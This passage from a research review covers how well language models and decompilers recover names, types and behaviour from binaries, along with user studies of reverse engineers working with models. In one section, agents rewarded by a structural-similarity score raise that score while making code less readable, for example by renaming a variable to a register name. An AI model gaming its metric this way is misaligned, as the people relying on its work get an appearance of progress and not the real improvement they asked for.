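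The results for types were poor, with every F1 score below 0.06. Won and colleagues give two main reasons. They count a type as correct only if it matches exactly, because even the signed and unsigned versions of an integer behave differently in C. Real programs also contain many user-defined types, such as the shop's `item` record, and a model has to reconstruct these from scattered uses. The second reason is plausible, but they didn't score user-defined and built-in types separately, so it remains untested.

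Mistakes that reveal little about how well the models understood the code may also have lowered their scores. The models did much worse than a simple rule in the earlier tests of DIRTY, which guessed the most common type for a variable's size and was right 24% of the time in new functions. The data and scoring differ, but such a large gap is odd for trained language models. Won and colleagues report that the models often skipped some placeholders, ran out of space or ignored the requested format. Some gave several variables the same name, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes answered with `local_` and a number, which is one of Ghidra's own placeholders.

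Won and colleagues then tested the models on 500 functions from ARM firmware, the software built into devices with ARM processors. The best score for function names was 0.05 on code from Ghidra and 0.08 on code from IDA Pro, and no score for types exceeded 0.04. Function names in firmware tend to be specific to the device. For example, `HAL_delay` is widely used in such devices but was missing from the training data.

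The models scored higher on variable names, but only with the decompiler they had been trained on. Five of the seven scored between 0.16 and 0.20 on Ghidra's output. On IDA Pro's output for the same functions, which differed only in how the code was written, those five scored between 0.01 and 0.03. A synthesizer's language usually differs from Ghidra's C much more than IDA Pro's output does, so accuracy on decompiled code may not carry over to synthesized code at all without new training.

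All seven models have 13 to 15 billion parameters and came out between 2023 and 2025. Won and colleagues left out larger commercial models, so the scores don't show what the strongest current models could do.

### Checking types by running the program

A model that only reads code cannot check whether a plausible type is correct. *LOHRE* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests its guesses by running the function. The system uses a general-purpose language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without special training.

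In one example, LOHRE analyzes a function that searches a hash table, a structure for looking things up quickly. The table's record has an eight-byte field that could hold either a large integer or a pointer, which is the address of other data. LOHRE runs the function twice in an emulator (software that imitates a computer). The first run puts the address of a small, suitably arranged record in the field, and the function follows it, finds an entry and continues. The second run puts an integer there, and the function crashes when it tries to read memory at that meaningless address. LOHRE therefore classifies the field as a pointer.

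Instead of a full history of each run, LOHRE gives the language model a summary of how the function used the field and a measure of how far the run got. This measure counts the different blocks of instructions that ran, plus the calls to outside functions. It can mislead because a wrong guess sometimes triggers a long error-handling routine, as happened with 9.7% of wrong guesses on the main test collection. LOHRE uses the summary to catch such cases.

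Running the code greatly improved the recovery of record layouts. On RealType, a collection of compiled C code, LOHRE recovered the correct size, field positions and field types for 57.9% of user-defined types, compared with 19.3% when Jiang and colleagues turned off the tests that run the code. On 4,280 functions from Windows components, accuracy was 35.6% with the tests and 9.2% without them. The method is slow for large programs, taking nearly seven minutes per function on average, and the emulator failed on 16.2% of the RealType cases.

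Variable names benefited less on RealType, where exact matches rose from 26.1% to 31.5%. LOHRE got only 16.7% of the user-defined types right when the field names also had to match. A crash can show that a field holds an address, but it can't show what the programmer named the field, such as `data`.

On the Windows functions, however, the tests raised exact matches for variable names from 12.4% to 30.6%. Jiang and colleagues took some of the correct answers from Microsoft's public documentation, which the language model may also have learned from. Once the model had the right layout, it could perhaps recognize a documented record and supply the published names. If so, the tests helped it recall existing documentation, which a synthesized program does not have.

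### Variables that never had a name

Even ordinary decompiled code contains variables that no programmer named. If the source says `return x + 5`, the decompiler may store the sum in a new variable, `v1`, and return that. In DIRE's data, the median function had five variables, only three of them with original names. Lacomis and colleagues let DIRE name the others but left those names out of the score. They point out that `sum` would be a helpful name for `v1` and `filename` a misleading one, but exact matching can't score either name without an original to compare it with.

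Every variable and function that a synthesizer creates is in the same position as this `v1`. REBENCH, SK2Decompile's naming reward and LOHRE's accuracy figures all need a human-written reference to compare against, whether by spelling or by meaning. If researchers asked programmers to name a set of synthesized functions and used their answers as the reference, a model's score would measure its agreement with people who had to guess from the same code.

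## Whether rewritten code still behaves like the original

Behaviour is easier to check than names, because a computer can run two versions of a function on the same inputs and compare the results. This check is especially important for LLM decompilers, where a language model writes whole functions instead of just filling in names. Some of these systems work from machine code and others rewrite a conventional decompiler's output, but both kinds can change what the code does.

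Researchers hold rewritten code to four standards, each stricter than the last. The first requires only that the code compiles. The second requires that it passes the tests supplied with a benchmark, and the third that it matches the original on many generated inputs. The fourth requires a proof that it behaves like the original on every input.

### Compiling and passing the supplied tests

In *DecompileBench*, Gao, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared decompilers on 23,400 functions from 130 open-source programs. When a decompiled function compiled, they put it back into its program in place of the original and ran the program on stored inputs. The replacement passed if each condition in the program came out true and false as many times as it had with the original function. This test is somewhat lenient, because a function that computes a wrong number would still pass if that number never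 affected a condition.

| Decompiler | Compiled | Same counts as the original |
|---|---|---|
| Hex-Rays | 58.3% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4o, rewriting Hex-Rays output | 55.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, rewriting Hex-Rays output | 58.2% | 25.4% |
| MLM, a model specialized in decompilation | 31.9% | 20.0% |

GPT-4o-mini's code compiled as often as the Hex-Rays code it started from, but passed tests much less often. In one case, Hex-Rays had produced an incomplete call to `xmlSAX2ErrMemory`. GPT-4o-mini replaced it with a call to `handle_xml_memory_error`, which doesn't exist. A C compiler building a shared library only warns about an undefined function, so the code compiled and then failed when it ran.

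*DecompileBench* reports in its abstract that decompilers based on language models were correct 52.2% less often, but this figure compares only MLM with Hex-Rays. The gap for GPT-4o was 17%, and newer models may well do better. Gao and colleagues also had another language model judge the quality of the code, and it rated MLM's code far above that of Hex-Rays, even though MLM's code was correct less than half as often.

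Code can also compile but be unusable because its signature is wrong. A function's signature gives the number, order and types of its arguments and the type of its result. If a decompiler made `stock_value` take the count first and the list second, the function would compile on its own, but the rest of the program couldn't call it correctly. Kohli and colleagues therefore count separately how often code compiles together with its caller. They compiled 500 C functions for nine processor types at five optimization levels, with and without symbols, giving 45,000 samples for each system.

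Agent4Decompile, the best system tested, produced code that compiled with its caller in 64% of cases and passed all the supplied tests in 58%. It repairs its code in several rounds, using errors from the compiler and test runs. SK2Decompile, which recovers structure and names with separate models, reached 53% and 33%. Nova, which works directly from assembly code, reached 9% and 3%. In 22% of cases, Agent4Decompile's code compiled to exactly the same bytes as the original, which is the standard used by the volunteers who rebuild console games.

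Stripping the symbols made little difference to the best systems. In the others it mainly reduced readability.

Kohli and colleagues also tested the effect of compiler feedback, using 50 functions at two optimization levels. After a language model saw the compiler's error messages once and revised its code, the share of functions that compiled with their callers rose by 32% and the share that passed the tests rose by 25.5%, both in relative terms. But a readability index fell by 18.3%, because the model added defensive code to satisfy the compiler.

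### Inputs grown from the original function

The tests supplied with benchmarks usually cover only a few inputs. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, by Liu, Raff and Micinski, describes a way to replace them with many more. It works as follows:

1. A tool writes a driver for the original function, a short program that turns a file of bytes into arguments and calls the function with them.
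2. A fuzzer, which repeatedly alters inputs to reach new parts of the code, runs the original for five or ten minutes and saves a collection of inputs.
3. The decompiled function replaces the original in the driver and runs on the same inputs.
4. The tool compares the returned value, the data written to memory that the caller can see, and the program's global variables. It also records crashes and runs that never finish.

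A rewritten function counts as a match only if it agrees with the original on every saved input. Those inputs reached between 74% and 97% of the branches in an average function, depending on the collection. Some matching functions may therefore differ from the original on other inputs, so the true rate of disagreement is at least as high as the measured one.

Liu and colleagues tested eight systems in nine configurations, along with Ghidra and Hex-Rays on their own, on 3,089 functions. Across the three collections that come with tests, 12,133 outputs passed every supplied test, but 4.9% of these diverged from the original on generated inputs. About three quarters of those gave a wrong result without crashing. The 12,133 seem to include unmodified output from Ghidra and Hex-Rays, since the other systems' pass rates account for fewer than 10,000. The divergence rate for language models alone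 is probably a little higher. Generated inputs also miss some errors: 1.2% of all the outputs tested both ways failed a supplied test but matched the original on every generated input.

Most functions in these collections are short and take simple numbers as arguments. Liu and colleagues also used 291 functions from real libraries on GitHub, which came without tests.

| System | Starting point | Compiled | Matched the original |
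|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | Binary | 75% | 74% |
| LLM4Decompile | Ghidra output | 90% | 62% |
| DeGPT-Qwen | Ghidra output | 74% | 69% |
| Hex-Rays | Binary | 81% | 78% |
| GLM-5.2 | Hex-Rays output | 80% | 71% |
| SK2Decompile | Hex-Rays output | 41% | 32% |

LLM4Decompile's rewrites of Ghidra's output raised the share of functions that compiled from 75% to 90%, but lowered the share that matched the original's behavior from 74% to 62%. The rewrites fixed 42 functions that hadn't matched in Ghidra's version and broke 77 that had. Compilation rate alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing between the two tools when the code needs to behave correctly.

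A rewrite can also remove the security hole an analyst is looking for. In another test, Liu and colleagues used 287 functions with publicly known security holes, along with inputs that should make them crash. LLM4Decompile produced 183 versions that compiled, but 25 of them no longer crashed. Ghidra's own output compiled far less often, but when it did, the crash always remained. An analyst who tested one of the 25 versions that didn't crash could wrongly conclude that the original program was safe.

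### The last band in `decode6`

A small function called `decode6` shows how a rewrite can pass every supplied test and still be wrong. It takes a position number `v` and converts it to coordinates in a grid. The grid consists of vertical bands, each six columns wide except the last, which takes whatever columns remain. Here is the calculation in simplified form:

```c
/* original */
last = (width - 4) / 6;
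col  = v / (height * 6);
band = 6;
if (col >= last) { col = last; band = width - last * 6; }
w  = v - col * height * 6;
*x = col * 6 + w % band;
*y = height - 1 - w / band;
```

SK2Decompile's version, with matching variable names for comparison, amounts to this:

```c
/* SK2Decompile */
band = 6;
last = (width - 4) / band;
col  = v / (height * band);
if (col >= last) { col = last; band = width - last * band; }
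w  = v - col * height * band;
*x = col * band + w % band;
*y = height - 1 - w / band;
```

The original uses the constant 6 for the width of the earlier bands and `band` for the width of the current one. SK2Decompile uses `band` for both. For position 100 in a grid 16 columns wide and 8 rows high, the two versions calculate:

| Step | Original | SK2Decompile |
|---|---|---|
| Full bands before this position | 2 | 2 |
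| Width of the last band | 4 | 4 |
| Positions in the earlier bands | 2 × 8 × 6 = 96 | 2 × 8 × 4 = 64 |
| Place within the last band | 100 − 96 = 4 | 100 − 64 = 36 |
| x | 12 + 0 = 12 | 8 + 0 = 8 |
| y | 7 − 1 = 6 | 7 − 9 = −2 |

The original returns (12, 6), but SK2Decompile's version returns (8, −2), which is outside the grid. None of the ten supplied tests uses a position in the last band. In the other bands `band` is always 6, so the two versions give the same results and SK2Decompile's passes all ten tests. On the generated inputs, SK2Decompile's version matched the original only 70 times out of 100.

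LLM4Decompile also passed the ten tests, but matched on only 66 of the 100 generated inputs. It had replaced a comparison based on division with one based on multiplication, and the product can become too large for a 64-bit integer. Liu and colleagues give the example of a grid ten billion columns wide and a billion rows high. Someone who knew that the function handled only ordinary images might reasonably ignore this error, but not the error on a grid of 16 by 8. Both errors count the same toward the divergence rates. The unmodified output of Ghidra and Hex-Rays matched on all 100 inputs.

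### Visible unknowns and plausible inventions

A conventional decompiler might print `*(_DWORD *)(a1 + 40)`, which means the four bytes that start 40 bytes after the address in `a1`. To turn this into ordinary C, a language model has to supply a record type and a field, perhaps `user->login_count`, though the binary contains neither name. Liu and colleagues identify the main pattern in their results as language models replacing the unknowns that conventional tools leave visible in the code with plausible inventions.

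The same pattern appears in code that doesn't compile. In 43% of Ghidra's failures, the compiler's error message pointed to an unresolved item that Ghidra had left in the code, such as `undefined4`. In the systems trained for decompilation, between 42% and 72% of the failures involved a name the model had introduced. An analyst who sees `undefined4` knows that something is missing, but could mistake an introduced name such as `login_count` for something recovered from the binary.

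Among the GitHub functions that compiled, 53% of those with an introduced field, type or called function diverged from the original, compared with 20% of the others. Liu and colleagues don't claim that these additions caused the errors. A function that uses many complicated types is harder to decompile and also gives a model more gaps to fill, so the difficulty of the code could explain both the additions and the errors. The difference remained among functions of similar length, so length alone doesn't explain it.

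"Invention" is also a rather broad label here. Liu and colleagues inspected 60 flagged outputs by hand and found that only 12% of the flagged items had no counterpart in the original program. Most were new names or substitutes for something real, such as a standard library function in place of a project's own version. Errors can occur without invention, as in `decode6`, where SK2Decompile merged two quantities that should have stayed separate.

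DeGPT-Qwen is the main exception to the pattern. Liu and colleagues created it by replacing the outdated language model in DeGPT with Qwen3.6. DeGPT edits a conventional decompiler's output in place. One role chooses the kind of edit, another proposes it, and a third accepts it only if a check suggests that the code's meaning is unchanged. DeGPT-Qwen removed just 16% of Ghidra's placeholders and similar leftovers, while the other rewriting systems removed between 40% and 98%. It diverged on only 5% of the GitHub functions and preserved every crash in the functions with security holes.

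Cautious editing leaves most of the unknowns for the reader to work out, but it can still make code easier to read, at least according to an automatic index. In tests by Kohli and colleagues, DeGPT with another language model improved readability over plain decompiler output by 0.31, compared with 0.05 for Agent4Decompile. But DeGPT's code compiled with its caller in only 30% of cases.

### Proving that two versions are equivalent

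Even a large collection of generated inputs can miss one that exposes a difference between two versions of a program. Symbolic comparison treats the inputs as unknowns and searches for values that would make the versions give different results. *Revisiting Re-executability* (2026) describes SYMDEC, a system that does this for decompiled code. When SYMDEC finds such values, it runs both versions on them to confirm the difference and uses the example to guide a repair. In more than half of the tasks, it produced code that passed the supplied tests and showed no difference in the symbolic comparison. In a single round of repairs, feedback from the symbolic comparison raised the average test pass rate by 3.2 percentage points over feedback from tests alone.

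No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent, for much the same reason as in Rice's theorem. The difficulty comes from loops and recursion, and *Faultless* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2026) gets around it by assuming that a rewrite keeps the original code's loops. The tool pairs up the loops and tries to prove that the two loops in each pair start from the same memory and change it in the same way on every iteration. It reports either "equivalent" or "unable to show equivalent". The second result doesn't mean that the rewrite is wrong, because the tool may have failed to find a proof.

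An analyst usually doesn't have the original source, so Faultless can compare a language model's rewrite with a conventional decompiler's output instead. That output has known quirks, such as a leftover value returned by a function that was meant to return nothing. Dramko and colleagues designed Faultless to ignore some of these differences, because otherwise it would reject even a perfect reconstruction of the source. On a realistic collection of functions, Faultless finished 90.1% of its checks in under a second.

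*DeCompCert* (Priya, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) offers a stronger guarantee for a much narrower set of programs. It decompiles code produced by CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, by working backwards through nine of the compiler's steps. For many of these steps, a search that may make mistakes proposes code, and a checker accepts the proposal only if it provably behaves like the lower-level version. If the search fails, DeCompCert returns no certified code.

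With the correct function signatures, DeCompCert succeeded on all 3,173 of its test cases. Without them, its main configuration succeeded on 76.1%, and longer searches and other improvements raised this to 82.4%. Even with DeCompCert, Priya and colleagues say that variable names "simply cannot be recovered", and the proof works equally well for any choice of names.

### When a score stands in for readability

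Rewritten code can behave exactly like the original and still be no easier to understand. In *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics*, Archibald and Thijssen (2026) asked language-model agents to improve decompiled code, and rewarded them for code that compiled to a binary with a structure similar to the original's. The similarity score rose from 0.5–0.7 to 0.85–0.95, but the code became harder to read. In one example, an agent renamed a variable from `result` to `rax`, the name of a processor register. The easiest way to get a high score was to keep the code close to the decompiler's version.

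Archibald and Thijssen then designed a Quantitative Readability Score that combines several measures:

QRS = G × (0.34 × LS + 0.33 × SS + 0.33 × IQ)

G is 1 if the structural similarity is at least 0.85, and 0.1 otherwise. LS is higher when a small language model can predict the code more easily. SS is higher for short functions with few branches and little nesting. IQ falls as stylistic faults such as placeholder names and `goto` statements become more frequent per line. LS, SS and IQ all range from 0 to 1.

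In two experiments on 210 simple binaries, agents guided by this score raised it by 0.42 and 0.51 on average. Much of the increase may have come from G rather than from better readability. None of the decompiled code compiled at first, so every program started with G at 0.1. If the part in brackets stays at 0.6, raising G from 0.1 to 1 lifts the score from 0.06 to 0.60, an increase of 0.54 even if the code is no easier to read.

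Archibald and Thijssen also acknowledge the weakness of using the same score to guide the agents and to judge the result. They didn't test whether people found the code easier to understand. Structural similarity is also a weak check on behaviour. SK2Decompile's faulty `decode6` has the same single branch as the original, so it might well score highly.

Agents have similar trouble with ordinary source code. *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?* (2026) found that agents' changes meant to improve readability added 28 lines on average, though the median was only six, and tended to lower a standard maintainability index. That index depends partly on the number of lines, so a lower score doesn't prove that people would find the new code harder to read.

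These measures would be particularly unreliable for a synthesized program. LS may give correct code a low score because it is unusual, or a wrong name a high score because it is familiar. In `f9`, `price * quantity` and `hourly_wage * hours` would probably get similar scores, because programmers often write both.

### Checking a rewrite of synthesized code

A reader of synthesized source has an advantage over a reader of a binary because they have the program's actual source rather than a reconstruction. If they ask a language model to rewrite `f17` in a more familiar style, they can run both versions and compare the results, since they also have `f3`, `f9` and everything else `f17` calls. Dramko and colleagues point out that an analyst working on part of a large binary often lacks the called functions, and so can't compile and test the decompiled code in the usual way.

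Suppose a language model simplifies `f9` like this:

```
original:  if a[2] > 0 then a[1] * a[2] else 0
rewrite:   max(0, a[1] * a[2])
```

For the record (7, 3, 4), both versions return 12, and for (7, 3, −4), both return 0. They agree whenever `a[1]` is zero or positive, so tests with ordinary prices would never show a difference. But for (7, −3, 4), the original returns −12 and the rewrite returns 0, and for (7, −3, −4), the original returns 0 and the rewrite returns 12. A fuzzer would quickly find such a case.

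The comparison shows that the rewrite changes what the program does, but it doesn't show which version the shop would want. Anyone who wants to know what the existing program will do still has to rely on the original code.

Equivalence may also be easier to prove for synthesized programs than for C, especially in a small language without pointers or global variables. But a tool like Faultless relies on the two versions having matching loops. If a rewrite replaces a `fold` with a formula that gives the answer directly, the tool might fail to prove the versions equivalent even though they are.

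Neither these checks nor an exact byte match can confirm that a name is correct. Where the evidence doesn't support a name, keeping an obvious placeholder such as `a[1]` would be safer than using a guess that the next reader may trust.

A comment that explains the code may be only partly testable. If a language model adds the comment "returned goods don't reduce the total" to `f9`, a reader can run `f9` to check that a negative `a[2]` gives 0, but can't learn from this whether a negative number means returned goods.

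## Analysts working with a language model

Scores for a language model's output don't show whether it helps a person understand a program, because an analyst may notice that a name is wrong or learn nothing from a good one. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, presented in February 2026, Basque, Doria and colleagues tested whether a model helps by having 48 people each analyse one program with a language model and another without one.

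### Two programs and a plug-in

The researchers first surveyed 153 reverse engineers who had used language models in their work. Of these, 104 found the models sometimes useful, 36 found them useful without qualification and 13 did not find them useful. The most common use was summarizing a function. Respondents complained about generic or misleading answers, especially on code that was large, obfuscated or highly mathematical.

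Basque and colleagues then built a plug-in for IDA Pro with the six features that respondents reported using. It could summarize a function, match it to a known algorithm, rename it, rename its variables, look for security holes and explain a library call. It also had a chat window. Participants could choose among models available in 2024 and 2025, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the default, GPT-4o.

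Half of the participants described themselves as experts and had six years' experience on average. The other half described themselves as novices and had two. Each participant worked on two programs and had the model for one of them, chosen at random. Both programs were stripped and had 26 functions. One was a 427-line server that encoded, compressed and encrypted its messages, and the other was a 461-line manager for encrypted files. Participants had to explain in writing how an attacker could read a secret file. They could read the code but not run it, so they couldn't do the experiments that most of the analysts observed by Votipka and colleagues relied on.

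A write-up could earn one point for each of seven facts, such as the administrator's built-in username, and an eighth for a fully correct solution. Two researchers scored the write-ups independently and agreed on 98% of the points. The "understanding rate" was the score divided by the minutes spent, which strongly favors speed. A score of 2 in ten minutes gives a rate of 0.2, while a perfect 8 in an hour gives only 0.13.

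### Novices gained and experts did not

With a model, the novices' average rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute. Basque and colleagues report an increase of about 98%, presumably calculated from unrounded figures. The novices' rate with a model no longer differed significantly from the experts'. The experts gained slightly from the model, but not significantly. A group of 24 is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

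Elsewhere, the paper gives the novices' rate without a model as 0.06. From 0.06, a rise to 0.07 would be an improvement of at most 36%, even with the most favourable rounding. The 0.06 is likely an average over all the novices' sessions, with and without a model, since the midpoint between 0.04 and 0.07 is 0.055. The scores support this explanation, because the paper gives 3.12 as the novices' average both without a model and over all sessions, and does the same with 4.79 for the experts. So the 98% is probably correct. But if 3.12 is the average for only the sessions without a model, novices scored no higher with one and just finished sooner.

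Participants thought the model helped them more than the measurements showed. Forty-four of the 48 agreed that it had helped them understand functions faster. That included at least 20 of the 24 experts, although the experts' rate barely changed. The analysts Yang and colleagues tested likewise preferred predicted names that didn't make them more accurate.

### Known algorithms and custom functions

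Basque and colleagues compared function names chosen by people and models with the programmers' original names. They checked the names by hand and accepted any with the same meaning, such as `handle_connection` for `handle_request`.

| Kind of function | Number of functions | Models' names correct | People's names correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known algorithms | 13 | 85% | 66% |
| Other functions | 37 | 57% | 65% |

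The paper reports the difference on known algorithms as significant but gives a p-value of 0.4, above its threshold of 0.05. This may be a misprint for 0.04. For the other functions, the difference between models and people was not significant.

A model has a clear advantage with known algorithms because its training data contain many published copies of them. The older name-recovery models similarly did better on familiar functions.

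A slide from Basque and colleagues' conference talk shows a model's summary of a decompiled function called `sub_2609`, which shifts and combines numbers and uses the constant 1640531527. The summary identifies the function as decryption with TEA, the Tiny Encryption Algorithm, but the arithmetic on the slide is that of XTEA, a later design by the same inventors. XTEA uses a running total to choose which part of the key to apply, whereas TEA applies the parts in a fixed pattern. The constant is a strong beacon for TEA because standard versions contain it, with or without a minus sign, but XTEA contains it too. The study's scoring scheme also calls the algorithm TEA, so nobody lost a point for the error. But an analyst who tried to decrypt the server's messages with a standard TEA library would get nonsense.

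The model changed how experts spent their time. With it, they were significantly faster on four functions that implemented known algorithms for decryption, decompression, sorting and decoding text. The abstract gives the largest gain as 2.4 times. The introduction gives it as a 238% fall in analysis time, but a time can't fall by more than 100%. On two custom functions, experts with a model took more than three times as long as those without. Basque and colleagues suggest that experts spent the time they saved on the custom code, which would explain why their overall rate hardly changed. Unhelpful answers about the custom code could also have slowed them down, and viewing times alone can't separate the two explanations.

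The scoring also favoured known algorithms, since five of the fourteen facts that earned points were algorithm names. A synthesizer may rediscover a published algorithm, but `f9` has no published original. The 57% is more relevant for functions like `f9`, and it may still be too high because people wrote the functions in the study.

A reader usually needs several names at once. As an illustration, suppose a model names five functions, each name has a 0.57 chance of being right, and the errors are independent:

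0.57 × 0.57 × 0.57 × 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.06

All five names would then be right only about 6% of the time. This figure may be misleading because errors in related functions are unlikely to be independent. A model that recognizes a file manager will probably name several of its functions correctly, while one that mistakes stock for wages will probably get several wrong. If the five names were always right or wrong together, all five would be right 57% of the time. That 57% is also an average for older models on functions that participants chose to ask about. A reader with four good names may well notice that the fifth doesn't fit.

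### A security hole that did not exist

Three participants wrongly reported that the server had a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets a program write past the end of a block of memory. A model had suggested it when they asked about security holes. All three spent more than twice the average time on the functions involved, and according to the slides, each submitted an incorrect solution early.

The slides describe these cases as three detected hallucinations in 1,517 responses, or less than 1%. The count includes only inventions that participants repeated in their write-ups, so it isn't an error rate for the models. It leaves out false claims that participants spotted and ignored. One expert, for example, recalled a model reporting a memory error that wasn't there. Three false reports are also a lot given that participants used the feature for finding security holes only 34 times.

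Models did not make mistaken write-ups more common overall. Of the 96 write-ups, 20 described something that was wrong or didn't exist, and half of those came from sessions without a model. The paper therefore doesn't support a summary by EURECOM, a French research institute that took part in the study, which says that models' suggestions led participants to pursue false hypotheses in about 20% of sessions.

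People who more often asked models to find security holes tended to score lower. The ten worst performers with a model asked an average of 3.43 questions per function, compared with 1.71 for the ten best. Neither result shows that asking lowered scores, because people who were already struggling had more reason to ask.

### Does naming a function help people understand it?

Participants who wrote more of their own labels (names, types and comments) tended to score higher. The number of labels the model inserted did not correlate with score, although these added considerably to the total. Experts averaged 84 labels per program with a model and 54 without, and novices averaged 67 with and 41 without.

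Basque and colleagues suggest that naming is part of understanding. To name a function, an analyst has to commit to a hypothesis, even an imperfect one, about its role. If a model supplies the name, the analyst can skip that step.

But people may simply name what they already understand. An analyst who can't work out a function will probably leave it as `sub_2609`, whereas the plug-in names any function on request. The names people chose would then correlate with high scores, and the model's names would not, even if nobody learned anything by choosing a name. The correlations in the study fit both explanations.

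Participants had higher understanding rates when they more often asked for a summary of a function and then renamed it themselves. This fits the hypothesis, but the renaming could again be a result of understanding, because only a summary that makes sense gives the reader a reason to rename the function.

Other studies are inconclusive. Mantovani and colleagues found no significant relationship between renaming and performance, but they studied smaller programs. *ReDefining Code Comprehension* (2025) treats function naming as a test of how well someone understands code, which makes sense if a good name reflects understanding the person already has.

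Names from someone else can help. *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which some participants received code with labels that named its algorithms. Their median score was 6 points, or about 23%, higher than that of participants without labels. This counts against a strong form of the hypothesis, in which only the act of naming helps. Highly experienced participants gained less than the others, much as experts gained little from a model in the study by Basque and colleagues.

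Comments from a language model are less reliable than labels from an experimenter. In *REx86*, Lea, Ghawaly and colleagues (2025) gave 43 students a small piece of practice malware and asked what it was for. In the fictional scenario, the government had banned all references to small mammals, and the program filled a computer with squirrel pictures, web addresses and a manifesto to incriminate its user. One group of students received comments and a chat window from a small language model trained further on assembly code, a second received the same kinds of help from the model without that extra training, and a third received neither.

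With the specially trained model, 53% of students identified the purpose, compared with 31% with the original version and 33% without help. None of these differences was statistically significant, and only nine students worked without help. The question is unusual because it concerns the author's purpose. The code shows that the program saves a picture of a squirrel, but only someone who knows about the ban can see why that would harm the user.

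Some indirect evidence also suggests that people better understand what they make themselves. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 35 participants looked for small changes planted in code. They found 88.5% in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with a language model, and 66.9% in unfamiliar code. But they found many of the changes by remembering the original code, and writing a program involves far more than choosing names.

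A better test would separate the effect of choosing names from the effect of having them. One group could name the functions in a program, and each person in a second group could receive the names chosen by someone in the first. After equal time with the code, both groups would answer the same questions about the program. If the first group did better, the act of naming would be the likely reason, since both groups would have the same names. Synthesized programs would suit this experiment well because nobody could already know the original names.

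### Newer models working alone

The models in these experiments with analysts are now old. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, several of them much newer, on the same two programs without human help. Some of its researchers had also worked on the earlier study. The models used IDA Pro through 61 commands and, like the human participants, could not run the programs. Each model analysed each program five times. Another model, GPT-5.1, graded the results on the same seven facts, and its grades agreed with human judgement in 94.5% of a sample of 200.

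| | Server, average score out of 7 | File manager, average score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

Doria and colleagues could statistically rule out that GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored more than one point below the ten best people. The other six models did not meet this standard on both programs. The three models took about 11 minutes per program, while the ten best people averaged 75 minutes on the server and 47 on the file manager.

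Some of the models may have seen the source code of both programs, because it was public before their training ended. Doria and colleagues say they can't rule this out. The scores also include the same five points for known algorithms. The scores are good evidence that current models can analyse a small, fairly conventional program, but weaker evidence about a program unlike anything in their training data.

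The three strong models could rename functions and add comments, but they never did. They also rarely returned to a function. In the median session on the server, repeat visits made up 8% of function views for the models and 86% for the ten best people. A program of this size fits easily into a model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, so the models may have less need for notes. These models, at least, can understand a small program without writing names down, though people may still need to do so.

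Doria and colleagues also replaced the decompiled functions with the original source code, including its names. The three strong models' average scores rose by only 0.27 points on the server, where they already scored at least 6.6 out of 7, and by 0.07 on the file manager. But the share of functions the models opened fell from 89% to 65% on the server and from 73% to 33% on the file manager. The names probably helped the models decide what to skip, much as names helped students find the right place to make changes in the Java applications. The source code also restored types and structure, which may explain part of the drop.

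This experiment doesn't show how much a newer model would help a person. Experts who gained little from GPT-4o might gain more from a model that can solve the whole task, if they can tell when the model is wrong.

### From 427 lines to a million

Small programs give a poor idea of how much work it would take to understand a large one. In the study by Basque and colleagues, experts spent an average of 64.55 minutes on the server's 427 lines, or about 6.6 lines a minute. At that pace, a million lines would take about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The understanding would still be only partial, because the experts scored an average of 5.38 out of 8.

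This estimate may be too high, since analysts of large programs skip most of the code. It may also be too low, because a large program has more connections between its parts and an analyst can forget the first functions before reaching the last. The pace comes from a program full of standard algorithms, which about half of the experts analyzed with a model's help.

At the pace of the three strong models in the newer study, the same calculation gives about 410 hours, and many copies of a model could work at once. But large programs may not fit into a context window. Doria and colleagues compared 4,000 real binaries with context windows of a million tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process). The decompiled code was too long to fit for 1.9% of Linux system programs and 39.1% of Windows applications. For those programs, a model has to choose what to read and keep a record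 of what it finds, as human analysts do.

A short overview of a large program takes much less time. *BinXSight* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts a stripped binary's functions into groups, has a language model summarize the most important groups and combines the results. It takes 24 seconds on average for a binary with about 3,400 functions. In a study, 27 experts gave the summaries good ratings, but ratings don't measure how much a reader has understood. The system also depends partly on the habits of human programmers. It treats neighbouring functions in a binary as related, because they often come from the same source file. In a learned library, two neighbouring functions may have nothing in common except that the search found one just after the other.

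The work of understanding a program built from such a library depends more on the number of different functions than on the number of lines. If a million lines consisted mostly of calls to 500 learned functions, a reader who understood those 500 would have done much of the work. But a wrong name for one of them could mislead the reader at every call.

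## Reading programs that search produced

Some researchers who build search systems have published the programs their systems found and described what they learned from reading them. DreamCoder (2020) and LILO (2023) are no longer current, but their learned functions are most like `f17` because they start out without names. In newer systems, such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites code that people started.

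### Identifying functions in DreamCoder's library

DreamCoder alternates between searching for programs that solve small tasks and turning fragments those programs share into library functions. In one experiment (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020), it started with 20 introductory programming tasks and a few operations from the 1959 version of Lisp. After about five days on 64 processors, it could solve all 20 tasks.

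One task was to subtract the numbers in one list from those in the same positions in another, so that [1 8 2] and [0 5 1] give [1 3 1]. Ellis and colleagues print DreamCoder's solution with every library function expanded into the original operations. The result is one dense expression, which contains this fragment:

```
(Y A (λ (v w) (if (nil? w) 0 (+ 1 (v (cdr w))))))
```

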